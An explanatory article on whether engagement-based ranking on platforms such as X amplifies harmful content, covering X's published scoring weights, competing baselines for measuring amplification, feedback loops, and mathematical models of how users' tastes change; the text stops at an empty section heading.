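# Do Recommender Systems Amplify Harmful Content or Reflect What Users Do?

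## How a feed is ranked and where feedback loops arise

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of a service sees. Facebook, X, TikTok and YouTube all use one for their main feeds, because their users post far more in a day than anyone could read. Most of these systems use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the user's predicted engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The older chronological feed lists posts from followed accounts, newest first, without predicting engagement. People have long disagreed about whether engagement-based ranking only reflects what users choose to look at or gives harmful content more reach than their choices would. Harmful content here means content that endangers the viewer, attacks other people or misleads.

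On 31 March 2021 Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs and a former UK deputy prime minister, published a 5,000-word defence of the company, "You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango". Its central claim, quoted in a news report archived by News Sniffer, was that "your News Feed is shaped heavily by your choices and actions". Clegg also wrote that people who blame machines for what they see should look in the mirror, according to City AM's *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed*. Critics blamed the feed's design. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* replied that Facebook engineers its feed mainly for profit and engagement, and that the idea that its users make free and informed decisions is a myth. The New York Review of Books called Clegg's essay evasive.

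Clegg also argued from incentives in an interview with Casey Newton, published in Platformer as *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*. Newton asked how Facebook could deny rewarding provocative content when polarising pages topped the lists of most-engaged pages. Clegg answered that most of what people see concerns pets, babies and holidays, and that advertisers, some of whom had boycotted Facebook the summer before, do not want their adverts beside hate speech. He said a company that hopes to keep its users for 10 or 20 years has no reason to use polarising material to hold them for 10 or 20 extra minutes. He also said that hate speech makes up seven or eight of every 10,000 pieces of content people see. That low rate does not show whether ranking amplifies hate speech, because a feed could show little of it and still show more than another ordering would. The company's long-term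 incentives also do not show how the feed ranks posts, since the software may sort them by the user's likely next reaction even if managers care about the next 20 years.

### One feed request on X

X, formerly Twitter, is the best place to see how that sorting works. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube keep their ranking code private (PPC Land, 2026), but Twitter published much of its code in March 2023, and X published a rebuilt system in several releases during 2026. The description below follows one request for X's default feed, "For You", through the 2026 code.

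When a user opens the app, the system loads their past likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts. For posts from everyone else, a component called Phoenix uses two neural networks, one to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and the other to do the same for each post. The system picks the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. The August 2026 code adds another source of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, SimClusters, which uses communities of users with shared interests. *x algorithm*, the description that Elon Musk's AI company xAI published with the May code, also lists sources for adverts and for suggestions of whom to follow. Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the 2023 pipeline to test its scoring rule by simulation. In *Why Does Misinformation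 Propagate Faster?*, they report that the candidate-gathering stage collected roughly 1,500 posts that year, about half of them from followed accounts.

The first filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts more than 48 hours old, and posts that come from accounts or contain words the user has blocked or muted.

Phoenix's second job is to predict how the user will react to each candidate post. It does this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the January description, traces this transformer to the company's own language model, Grok-1. The transformer takes in the user's past reactions and estimates the probability of each possible reaction to each post. Some reactions are welcome to the author (a like, a reply, a repost, a new follower) and others are not (a tap on "not interested", a mute, a block,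 a report). The estimates for one post don't depend on the other candidates. X states that it has removed every hand-written feature from this step, so anything the model encodes about angry or calm posts was learned from what users did.

The system adds the predictions into one score, using a formula set out in the next part, and then makes some corrections, which Antipov (2026) lists in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the August code. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author. It lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts so that one account cannot fill the feed, and it spaces out posts that resemble each other. It also raises a few new posts by accounts with under 1,000 followers to about 15th or 16th place.

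The safety checks come last. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, explains that the system selects 50 posts and shows 35 because it expects these checks to remove some. X labels posts for spam, graphic violence, abuse, incitement to hatred and other problems. If a post has certain labels, X stops recommending it to people who don't follow its author, however high its score, but followers can still see it. A post that angers or misleads people without receiving a label isn't restricted in this way, and its place depends on its score.

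### The scoring formula

For a given user and post, the score is

S = Σₖ wₖpₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k (a like, say) and wₖ is the weight that X gives to that reaction. The system multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results. The probabilities are forecasts. The weights are a decision by the company about how much each reaction should count, and X can change them in a moment without retraining anything.

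In 2023 Twitter set the weight of a reply at 13.5, a repost at 1.0 and a like at 0.5, so a given probability of a reply added 27 times as much to a post's score as the same probability of a like. Suppose a user's feed has two candidate posts, a calm one that many people would like but few would answer, and a provocative one that would get fewer likes but more replies. The probabilities below are illustrative.

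| | Calm post | Provoking post | Weight, 2023 | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.005 | 0.03 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Probability of a repost | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.1275 | 0.435 | | |
| Score with the August 2026 weights | 0.085 | 0.18 | | |

With the 2023 weights, the calm post scores 0.05 for likes, 0.0675 for replies and 0.01 for reposts, or 0.1275 in all. The provoking post scores 0.02, 0.405 and 0.01, or 0.435 in all. It ranks first although the user is less than half as likely to like it, and nearly all of its score comes from a 3 per cent chance of a reply. The formula has no term for what the reply contains, so "well put" and "you are a disgrace" count the same.

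The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0 and left the like and repost weights unchanged. The provoking post now scores 2.1 times as high as the calm post, down from 3.4 times, but still ranks first. Even if the user followed only the account that posted the calm one, the 0.75 factor would leave the provoking post ahead, at 0.135 against 0.085. With these probabilities, the calm post would rank first only if the reply weight fell below 1.2.

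Three reactions are a simplification. Antipov's list for August also gives 5 to a quote and to a share by direct message, 4 to a new follow, and 20 to copying the post's link, the largest positive weight among the usual actions. The negative weights are far larger: −43.2 for "not interested", −31.2 for a block, −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report. X clarified on 14 August that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will react, not the number of reports a post has collected. Some readers of the code had wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a huge weight it would hardly affect the ranking.

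Those negative terms could reverse the result in the example. The provoking post leads by 0.095 under the August weights. That lead would disappear if the model's predicted chance of the user tapping "not interested" were just 0.22 percentage points higher for the provoking post than for the calm one, or if the predicted chance of a report were about 0.04 percentage points higher. The published formula alone therefore cannot show whether X favours provocation, because the answer depends on very small probabilities from a model that outsiders cannot run.

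The effect of a heavy reply weight also depends on the kind of harmful content. Li and Gao compared posts from the 2024 US election that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0 per cent of all replies, reposts and quotes for posts linking to sites on lists of unreliable publishers, against 46.4 per cent for posts linking to mainstream news. Weighting replies heavily may well promote quarrels more than false news, which people tend to pass on without comment.

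### What X has published and what stays hidden

In March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter had to publish the formula's weights separately because it adjusted them often and so kept them in a file outside the code. It withheld the trained models and the user data behind them for privacy reasons, and it also withheld most of the code for detecting posts that break its rules.

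The code for X's new system appeared on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's review found that it included the full sequence of stages and a list of 15 reactions that the model predicts, but no weights, trained model or training data, and nothing on adverts, which Musk had promised to include. A release on 15 May extended the list to 19 reactions but still lacked the weights. It included a small version of Phoenix that anyone can run at home, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. That copy is frozen, while the larger model in service keeps training on new reactions.

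X published the weights on 13 August, along with the filters and the code it uses to train and run Phoenix. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relays a TechCrunch report, puts the published code at 10 to 15 times its former size. X also began testing a page that shows users whether its labels have limited their posts. The release was an advance on January's, but the weights seem to have changed soon afterwards. Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had moved in four steps from −43.2 to −55.72. That is one person's reading of the code, but it fits what Narayanan observed in 2023, when Twitter changed its published weights within weeks. The August column in the table above may therefore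 be out of date.

The most important part of the system, the trained model, remains private. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the August code, lists as missing the trained numbers of the live Phoenix model, the advert auction, and the code for how X builds each user's history of actions. The scoring weights show how much a predicted reply counts, but only the trained model, which learns from data, predicts which posts a given person will reply to. Narayanan holds that data matters much more than code here, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

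Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist in Hamburg, drew a stronger conclusion from the January release in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. He argued that populist and right-wing accounts collect a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and outrage, so a model trained on those reactions will favour such accounts even if no engineer writes a rule to that effect. The mechanism is plausible, but he inferred it from how such models train and had no measurements of what X's feed shows. The code is not enough to test the claim. The public also has only X's word that the live system matches the code, though Musk promised on 15 July to invite outside reviewers to check, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

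### Short-video feeds

TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels rank by the same general method as text feeds, but their main signal is how the user watches each clip. A text feed starts from the accounts a user follows and relies on clicks. A short-video feed plays one clip at a time, mostly from strangers, and the user need not follow anyone. The system records how long the user watches each clip, whether they let it replay, and how soon they swipe it away. Every clip produces data even if the user never presses a button, so a new account can have a recognisable profile after one sitting.

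People can spend time viewing something without wanting more of it, as when they slow down to look at a road accident. Economists distinguish between revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preference, which is what they say they want. The two can differ most easily when the behaviour is involuntary. Narayanan praised Twitter's 2023 formula for not predicting how long a user would pause over a post, arguing that ranking by such pauses spreads trashy material that people stare at but would never share. X's 2026 model, by contrast, predicts both whether a user will linger and for how long.

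### Five feedback loops

So far the account has followed a single request. A platform answers such requests all day, records what users do with the results, and uses the record for the next round. A feedback loop is a cycle in which the system's output changes the behaviour from which the system then learns. Ranked feeds contain at least five:

1. The training loop: the model trains on reactions to its own choices. If the feed never offers a user gardening videos, the user cannot react to one, and the next version of the model has no sign that the user would have enjoyed them.
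2. The taste loop: users' tastes shift with what they see. A man who watches a few boxing clips because they happen to come up grows fond of the sport and starts to search for it.
3. The following loop: users follow accounts that the feed has shown them. A woman follows a commentator after one recommended post, and from then on the commentator's posts reach her as posts from an account she chose.
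4. The popularity loop: popular items gain more exposure. A joke that gets 50 likes in its first hour goes out to more people, whose likes carry it further, while an equally good joke with a slow start disappears.
5. The poster loop: people who post make more of what the ranking rewards. A councillor notices that insults bring in ten times as many replies as notes on the budget, and writes more insults.

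All five loops depend on human reactions, so Clegg's tango is a fair description of them. That does not mean the feed merely reflects its users. Once the loops have run for a while, a user's reactions are partly a product of earlier rankings, so a platform that cites them as proof of what the user wanted is relying on evidence its own system helped to create. The loops can also work against harmful content. When a user keeps tapping "not interested" on abusive posts, the model learns to predict more such taps, and the feed ranks those posts lower.

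Several of the loops are visible in X's code. In the August version, the formula gives a predicted follow eight times the weight of a like, so the feed favours posts that are likely to create new follows. Once the user follows an account, its posts are no longer subject to the 0.75 reduction for accounts the user does not follow. The training loop appears in how X handles complaints. Antipov explains that X counts a block or a report in its ranking only if the post reached that person through the home feed. This rule keeps organised groups from burying a post by sharing a link to it and reporting it en masse, but it also means that, for these signals, the system draws only on reactions to posts it selected. The boost for small accounts works against the popularity loop by giving unknown authors some early views they would not otherwise get.

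Posters themselves provide evidence for the poster loop. After the May release, helloai advised readers who want reach on X to write posts that spark replies and then answer those replies, because the 2023 formula had given an answered reply a weight of 75. According to Mick, X began to respond in November 2026 by introducing labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. The stated effect is that predicted replies no longer count towards the score of a post labelled as reply bait. The public code does not include the final switch for this measure, so it may or may not be in force.

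Feedback loops also make it hard to predict how a post's score will affect the size of its audience. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four. A higher score puts a post in front of more people, and the reactions of some of them alter the predictions for the next people. Narayanan pointed out that the resulting gain in readers could therefore be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on the post and on who sees it, although many people assumed it would match the multiplier. Only Twitter could have known the size of the effect, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

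## What counts as amplification

Twitter's boost for paying subscribers had an obvious point of comparison in the same post without the multiplier, but claims that a feed amplifies hatred or falsehood often lack one. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, reviewed how lawmakers and researchers use the word and found three meanings. The first is that a post reached a larger audience than it would have under another design. The second is only that the platform showed the post, in which case platforms amplify everything they carry. The third is that users saw something they had not asked for, which is hard to apply because people use recommender systems partly to find things they didn't know to ask for.

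Clegg and his critics disagree about what people would see if Facebook ranked posts differently, so amplification has to be understood in its comparative sense. It is the additional exposure to a kind of content that people get from the ranked feed compared with a stated alternative feed, called the baseline.

### The amplification ratio

The usual measure is

A = s₁ / s₀ − 1

where s₁ is the content's share of the ranked feed and s₀ is its share of the baseline. If the two shares are equal, A is zero. If the ranked feed contains twice the share, A is 100 per cent, and if it contains half, A is −50 per cent.

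*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare X's two feeds. The formula is adapted from *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021), which compared reach, the number of users who encountered a given set of tweets. A tweet counted as encountered if half of it stayed on screen for half a second. Amplification of 50 per cent meant that users with the ranked feed were 50 per cent more likely to encounter one of the tweets than users with the chronological feed. Reach can rise for every kind of content at once if people with a ranked feed scroll further, but shares add up to 100 per cent, so one kind of content can gain share only if another loses it.

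Measured amplification also depends on whether accounts are grouped. Huszár and colleagues found that amplification differed between parties when they pooled each party's tweets, but found no significant link with party when they calculated an amplification ratio for each politician. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap.

A ratio also doesn't show how many more posts of a given kind the viewer sees. If ranking raises gory videos from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of a feed, amplification is 200 per cent, but the viewer sees only two more in every 1,000 posts. Raising political posts from 30 to 40 per cent adds 100 in every 1,000, though amplification is only 33 per cent. Morosini and colleagues therefore also report the difference between the shares, which they call algorithmic lift. They need it for daily data because an account's chronological feed often contains no toxic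 posts on a given day, so calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero.

Every figure depends on who defines the category. The same team counts a post as toxic if a classifier scores it above 0.5, and as polarising only if it sets social groups against each other in a moral conflict, so merely mentioning religion isn't enough. Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, would give the most say in defining harmful content to the communities it harms most.

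### One feed, five baselines

In an invented example, hostile posts make up 3 per cent of all posts on a platform, 5 per cent of posts from the accounts a woman follows, and 12 per cent of her ranked feed. She reacts to hostile posts twice as often as to others, but says they should make up 2 per cent of what she sees.

| Baseline | What counts as her own choice | Hostile share | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
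| Chronological feed | Whom she follows | 5% | 140% |
| Random selection from the whole platform | Nothing | 3% | 300% |
| Exposure in proportion to engagement | Whom she follows and what she reacts to | 9.5% | 26% |
| Stated preference | What she says she wants | 2% | 500% |
| No recommendations at all | What she looks for herself | Unknown | Unknown |

Of every 100 posts from her followed accounts, 5 are hostile and 95 are not. For the engagement row, the hostile posts count double, which makes them 10 parts out of 105, or 9.5 per cent. The actual share, 12 per cent, is 1.26 times that.

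A defender and a critic of the platform can agree on the facts about this feed but disagree about whether it amplifies hostility, because they disagree about which of the user's acts count as choices. The defender can say the feed reflects her behaviour, since her own reactions account for nearly two thirds of the rise in hostile content from 5 to 12 per cent. The critic can say the feed amplifies hostility, since its hostile share is more than twice that of the accounts she follows and six times what she says she wants.

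Researchers most often choose the chronological feed as the baseline, partly because some platforms offer one. It controls for whom people follow, but following an account doesn't let users choose which of its posts they see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that a ranked feed might therefore contain more emotional posts because users prefer them among all the posts from accounts they follow. Chronological order also has biases: it favours accounts that post often and doesn't filter out spam. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new upload would be useless. On X, the "For You" feed includes posts from strangers, so the ratio measures the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone.

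Random selection can amplify sensitive content because it ignores what users want to avoid. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared recommendations with each user's own history and counted the items that carried content warnings, such as one for blood and gore. Recommending the most popular items produced the most amplification on one dataset, and random selection produced the most on the other. The personalised algorithms produced the least, and recommended fewer items with warnings than the users' histories contained. A system that adapts to a user's history can therefore serve someone who avoids gore better than random selection does.

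A recommender comes closest to reflecting what users do when it shows each kind of content in proportion to their engagement with it. Researchers call a recommender's fit to its users' preferences calibration, and *Crank up the volume* (Lin and Mobasher, 2019) used this notion to show that some types of algorithm distort those preferences more than others. A ranked feed can exceed the proportional baseline even if its predictions are perfect, because it puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement first, however small their lead. If 50 of 1,000 candidate posts are hostile, and a user has a 2 per cent chance of reacting to each hostile post and a 1 per cent chance of reacting to each of the others, proportional exposure would make 9.5 per cent of the feed hostile. A system that sorts by predicted reaction and shows the top 50 would show only hostile posts. Real feeds are more mixed,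 because predictions vary from post to post and rules such as X's spacing of similar posts soften the effect, but small differences in appeal can still produce large differences in exposure.

Using stated preference as the baseline means doubting that reactions reveal what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill. A platform that treats reactions as wishes can make the same mistake as the host, even if, like the platform in the paper's model, it aims only to make its users happy. Longer sessions may mean that people are happier or that they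 are acting more on impulse, and the platform can't easily tell which from their reactions.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) defines a system as amplifying a topic if people who get little value from the topic systematically consume it. Finding out what people value is difficult. They may report the preferences they wish they had, and few could say what percentage of their feed should be hostile. It is easier to ask about one post at a time, as Milli and colleagues did in an audit of Twitter.

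The last baseline removes recommendations altogether, leaving only what people search for or open themselves. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), mention a wider version, the exposure people would have had if the platform didn't exist, which nobody can observe. For overtly harmful content, they suggest dropping the baseline and counting how many people see it. If 10,000 teenagers watch a video that encourages self-harm, that is a problem even if a chronological feed would have brought it 12,000 viewers. Clegg's figure for hate speech is a count of this kind.

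### Past rankings distort the baseline

Researchers take their baselines from platforms that have ranked posts for years, so feedback loops have already shaped the data. Three confounders distort comparisons with these baselines: earlier recommendations partly built users' follow lists, engagement logs cover only the posts the system showed, and posters have already adapted to the ranking.

Lum and Lazovich simulate 100 accounts, with interests drawn from the same distribution, to show how biased follow lists affect measured amplification. In each round, every account posts a number, and the system shows users the posts closest to their own but gives a favoured group an undeserved boost. Users follow each account they see with a probability of 5 per cent. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich measure amplification against a chronological feed. If the boost has stayed constant, they find no amplification,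 however strong the boost, because the same bias has shaped the follow lists that determine the chronological feed. If the first 50 rounds are fair, a strong boost introduced afterwards gives the favoured accounts about four times their chronological exposure, or amplification of 300 per cent. If they weaken the boost after round 50, the system appears to discriminate against the favoured accounts.

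Real people don't follow accounts at random, so the distortion may be smaller in practice, but it does occur. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) summarises an experiment on X in which people followed new accounts after seeing the ranked feed and kept them when they switched to the chronological one. In the worked example, suppose only 3 per cent of posts from the accounts the woman followed were hostile before the platform began suggesting accounts to her. Amplification would be 300 per cent measured against that older list, compared with 140 per cent against the current one.

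Engagement logs have a different flaw. Users have come across only a tiny fraction of the available posts, as Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), and that fraction is not a random sample. The woman reacted twice as often to hostile posts, but the system had picked those posts because they were likely to provoke her. If she would react to a typical hostile post only 1.2 times as often as to other posts, the proportional share falls from 9.5 to 5.9 per cent and amplification rises from 26 to 102 per cent. The error could also run the other way, since the system picked the calm posts for their appeal too. Only her reactions to posts shown at random would establish the size and direction of the error.

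A chronological feed on today's platforms does not show what people would write if every feed were chronological, because ranking also influences what they post. *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) reports that when Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers posted more sensational stories about crime. The paper proposes measuring how the distribution of posts changes when one algorithm replaces another and users' behaviour stays constant. It also recommends that every study report its time horizon, because in some experiments users took three to six months to adapt. Even in a controlled experiment, the users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed still saw what people with ranked feeds had chosen to share. Huszár and colleagues expected this to shrink the difference between the groups, and concluded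 that their figures were probably too low.

Ranking algorithms influence whom users follow and what people post, which tends to make a chronological feed resemble the ranked one. Studies that use a chronological feed as the baseline therefore probably understate any amplification they find, and finding none does not rule it out.

### Exposure, people and society

Even if a study overcame these problems and showed that ranking doubles the number of hostile posts people see, it would not show that anyone had become more hostile, or that public life had. People arguing about social media often treat three questions as one: whether exposure rises, whether people change, and whether society changes.

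Exposure is what appears in people's feeds, and researchers can record it. Some harm comes from exposure alone, since a person who receives abuse or sees a killing can suffer from it without changing their opinions.

To find out whether a feed changes people, researchers have to compare similar people who had different feeds. They often measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Exposure can rise without widening that gap if people scroll past the extra posts or already hold firm views.

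Changes in society are the hardest to detect because they also affect the control group. Narayanan explains that experiments on users assume each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. Suppose ranking rewards politicians for insults, and parliament becomes more hostile as a result. This affects people with chronological feeds too, so comparing the two groups would show no difference.

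Pisani and colleagues study one collective outcome, the degree to which politicians and news outlets have separate audiences. In their simulation of Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022, moving all users to chronological feeds reduced that separation in every run. Field experiments with chronological feeds had found no detectable change in affective polarization. The results are compatible because audiences can mix without changing their feelings toward political opponents. However, the simulation makes the strong assumption that users could never discover an account they had not retweeted the month before.

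### Is it neutral to give people what they click on?

Twitter wrote that "all algorithms amplify" when it published its study of political amplification in October 2021. It considered amplification a problem only if the preferential treatment came from how the company had built the algorithm, not from how people interacted with it. On this view, a platform that shows people what they click on is neutral, and users who tire of hostile posts can train the model to show fewer.

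Narayanan finds similar thinking at Facebook, where engineers who base their decisions on data do not need their own view of which content should do well. There is good reason for this restraint, because employees would otherwise have to decide which kinds of speech deserve an audience, and people on all sides of politics already accuse the platforms of bias.

People's interactions affect the ranking only through the weights the company chose. In the scoring example, a low enough reply weight put the calm post first even though the user's predicted reactions stayed the same. The company also chooses which reactions to count. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views rather than thumbs or surveys because they had far more data on views. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it isn't evidence that finishing a video is a better sign of what a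 person wants than a survey answer.

A defender can answer that this objection applies to every feed. Chronological order also reflects a decision to count follows and recency and ignore everything else, and Narayanan agrees that there is no neutral way to design social media. The objection doesn't prove that engagement-based ranking is worse than the alternatives, but it does mean that a company cannot pass all the responsibility to its users by pointing at their clicks. The company's part depends on how much the harmful share of a feed changes when the weights change and the users do not. If every plausible set of weights left the woman's feed about 12 per cent hostile, the hostility would come mainly from her reactions and the accounts she follows. If the share ranged from 4 to 20 per cent depending on the weights, the company would be choosing how hostile her feed was.

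## Mathematical models and simulations

A feedback loop can turn a small choice by the company into a large difference in the feed. Suppose 5 per cent of a feed is harmful, and each round of ranking and retraining multiplies the odds of harmful content by 1.2. The odds are the harmful share divided by the rest, so they start at 5 to 95. If s is the share in one round, the share in the next is

s′ = 1.2s / (1 + 0.2s)

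One round raises the share from 5 to 5.9 per cent, an amplification of only 19 per cent. After ten rounds the share is about 25 per cent, after 17 it is more than half, and it tends towards 100 per cent. A study that compared feeds over a single round would miss most of this growth.

If the platform draws a tenth of every round fresh from the original pool, in which 5 per cent of posts are harmful, the harmful share still climbs but settles near 46 per cent. At that level, the fresh posts lower the share as much as the loop raises it. The share settles near 15 per cent if a fifth of each round is fresh, and near 9 per cent if three tenths are. Once more than a sixth of each round is fresh, the loop alone can no longer make a small harmful share grow, because five sixths of 1.2 is 1.

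In a loop of this kind, the share of harmful content keeps rising unless something brings the growth per round down to zero. Fresh posts can do that, as can moderators who remove more as the share rises or users who tire of what they see. If the factor is exactly 1, the share stays at 5 per cent, which is pure reflection. With a factor of 0.9, it falls to 1.8 per cent after ten rounds.

The arithmetic isn't enough to explain why the factor is 1.2. Users may react more to harmful posts, the company may have chosen weights that favour those posts, or both may be true. Theorists have tried to derive the factor from assumptions about people and ranking systems, and their results depend most on whether they assume that people's tastes can change.

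### Interests that run away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, assume that tastes do change. The team, from Google DeepMind, describes a user's interest in an item a at time t by a number μₜ(a), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. Interests are degenerate if they drift without limit from where they started. There are two versions, and both must hold with probability one:

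- weak degeneracy: lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞
- strong degeneracy: lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞

Under weak degeneracy, the interests eventually pass any given limit but may come back within it, whereas under strong degeneracy they eventually stay beyond it.

To separate the user's effect from the system's, the paper first models a system that makes no choices and shows one item repeatedly. Weak degeneracy then requires only that the next showing always has some chance of raising the user's interest when it is above some threshold, and some chance of lowering it when it is below. Even an interest that tends to return to normal can meet this condition, since a long enough run of random changes in one direction will carry it past any limit, so we can learn little about real people from weak degeneracy. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change has a maximum size and that, far from the middle, the average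 change moves the interest further out by at least some fixed amount.

The simplest case is a linear rule, μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially, much as the odds did above. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however often the system shows the item. The sign of k is a property of users that the theorems assume. Jiang and colleagues accept that a recommender can speed up or slow down degeneration, but that even random recommendations will slowly produce it in a user whose interests are prone to runaway growth.

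Better predictions make a user's interests drift faster. A system that knows the user's interests perfectly shows the items the user likes most, the user clicks on them, the interest grows, and the system shows the same items again. A less accurate system sometimes shows something else and interrupts this cycle. The simulation had one user, 100 items and 5,000 rounds, with five items shown in each round. Interests started between −1 and 1. A click raised the user's interest in an item by a fixed step of at most 0.01, and showing the item without a click lowered it by the same amount. Over 30 runs, the systems with perfect knowledge produced the fastest drift and random selection the slowest. Two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound, came in between. Under every system except random selection, both the feed and the user's strongest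 interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items whose appeal is uncertain. Adding a little random noise to the perfect system made the drift faster, because the system began showing items whose appeal grew more quickly than that of the old favourites. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. Steadily adding new items was more reliable, since no item then has to appear for ever. This stopped the drift under both learning algorithms but only slowed it under the perfect systems.

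The constant arrival of new posts on social platforms may not solve this problem, even on X, which filters out posts older than 48 hours. An item in this model can also be a category, so a supply of new posts that all stir up anger at the same group would count as one item shown endlessly.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, reach a similar result for a learning algorithm that news and music services use. Their simulated users are drawn towards whatever the system recommends, while the algorithm assumes that tastes are fixed. Under some conditions it still learns what the population likes. The more it exploits what it has learned instead of exploring, the more it can polarise users' preferences. Neither paper is about harm. In the technical sense, an interest in steam trains that grows without limit is as degenerate as one in conspiracy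 theories.

### Tastes drawn towards the feed

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give a rule for how each recommendation changes a person. They represent a user's taste p and an item q as arrows of length one. The affinity between them, p·q, runs from −1 for complete dislike to 1 for a perfect match. After the user consumes the item, the new taste is

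p′ ∝ p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length one, where η sets how impressionable the user is. Someone who likes the item moves towards it, and someone who dislikes it moves away.

Each time the system shows the same item, the part of the user's taste that matches it grows by a factor of 1 + η relative to the rest. With η = 0.2, this is the same factor of 1.2 as in the small model, but here it applies to the user's taste instead of the feed. Even with η = 0.1, a user with a faint liking of 0.1 reaches an affinity of 0.74 after 25 showings and 0.996 after 50. A user who starts at −0.1 reaches −0.74 and −0.996 after the same numbers of showings.

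In this model, a platform can win a user's approval with little effort by picking any item the user mildly likes and repeating it until the user loves it. The platform's records would then show a very close match between the feed and the user's taste, even though the feed had largely created that taste.

Dean and Morgenstern therefore give the system a different goal, which is to keep users' tastes close to where they began. They prove that if the available content is varied enough, a suitable mix of items will pull users' tastes in directions that roughly cancel out. Users still get posts that suit them, so in principle personalisation doesn't have to change people's tastes. Removing personalisation would not necessarily protect users. Dean and Morgenstern report earlier work in which everyone received the same randomly chosen content, under the same rule of attraction and repulsion, and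 the population still split into two opposed camps.

Boredom can counteract amplification. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people soon tire of recommendations that are too similar. They call this a negative feedback loop, meaning one that damps itself, but their own model omits it. In the small model, suppose the factor of 1.2 drops by 0.02 for each percentage point by which the harmful share exceeds 5 per cent. The factor reaches 1 when the share is 15 per cent, and the feed settles there even without fresh posts or moderators. Boredom may offer less protection, however, if users who tire of mild provocation want something stronger.

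Harm enters the mathematics explicitly in a paper by researchers at Cornell, Northeastern and Facebook's parent company, Meta. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, imagine a platform that never recommends anything harmful. A user who doesn't fancy the recommendations goes looking elsewhere, where some of the content is harmful. If tastes are fixed, then

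P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × h

where h is the chance that the user's own search ends in something harmful. The platform can't change h, so the more clicks it gets, the less harm users come to. Ranking by predicted engagement is the best policy on both counts. This is about as good a formal case for engagement-based ranking as anyone has made, and it rests on two assumptions, a perfect filter and unchanging tastes.

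The paper drops the second assumption. If tastes move towards whatever the user picks, harmless recommendations can raise h by leading the user closer to harmful material. If a company adds a penalty for harm to its ranking formula but still treats tastes as fixed, the penalty may change nothing. The team tested its methods on film ratings, using parental guidance from the film site IMDb to decide which films counted as harmful. In a test where the simulated users followed the model's own rule, methods that allowed for changing tastes did up to 77 per cent better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm.

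### Training on the system's own choices

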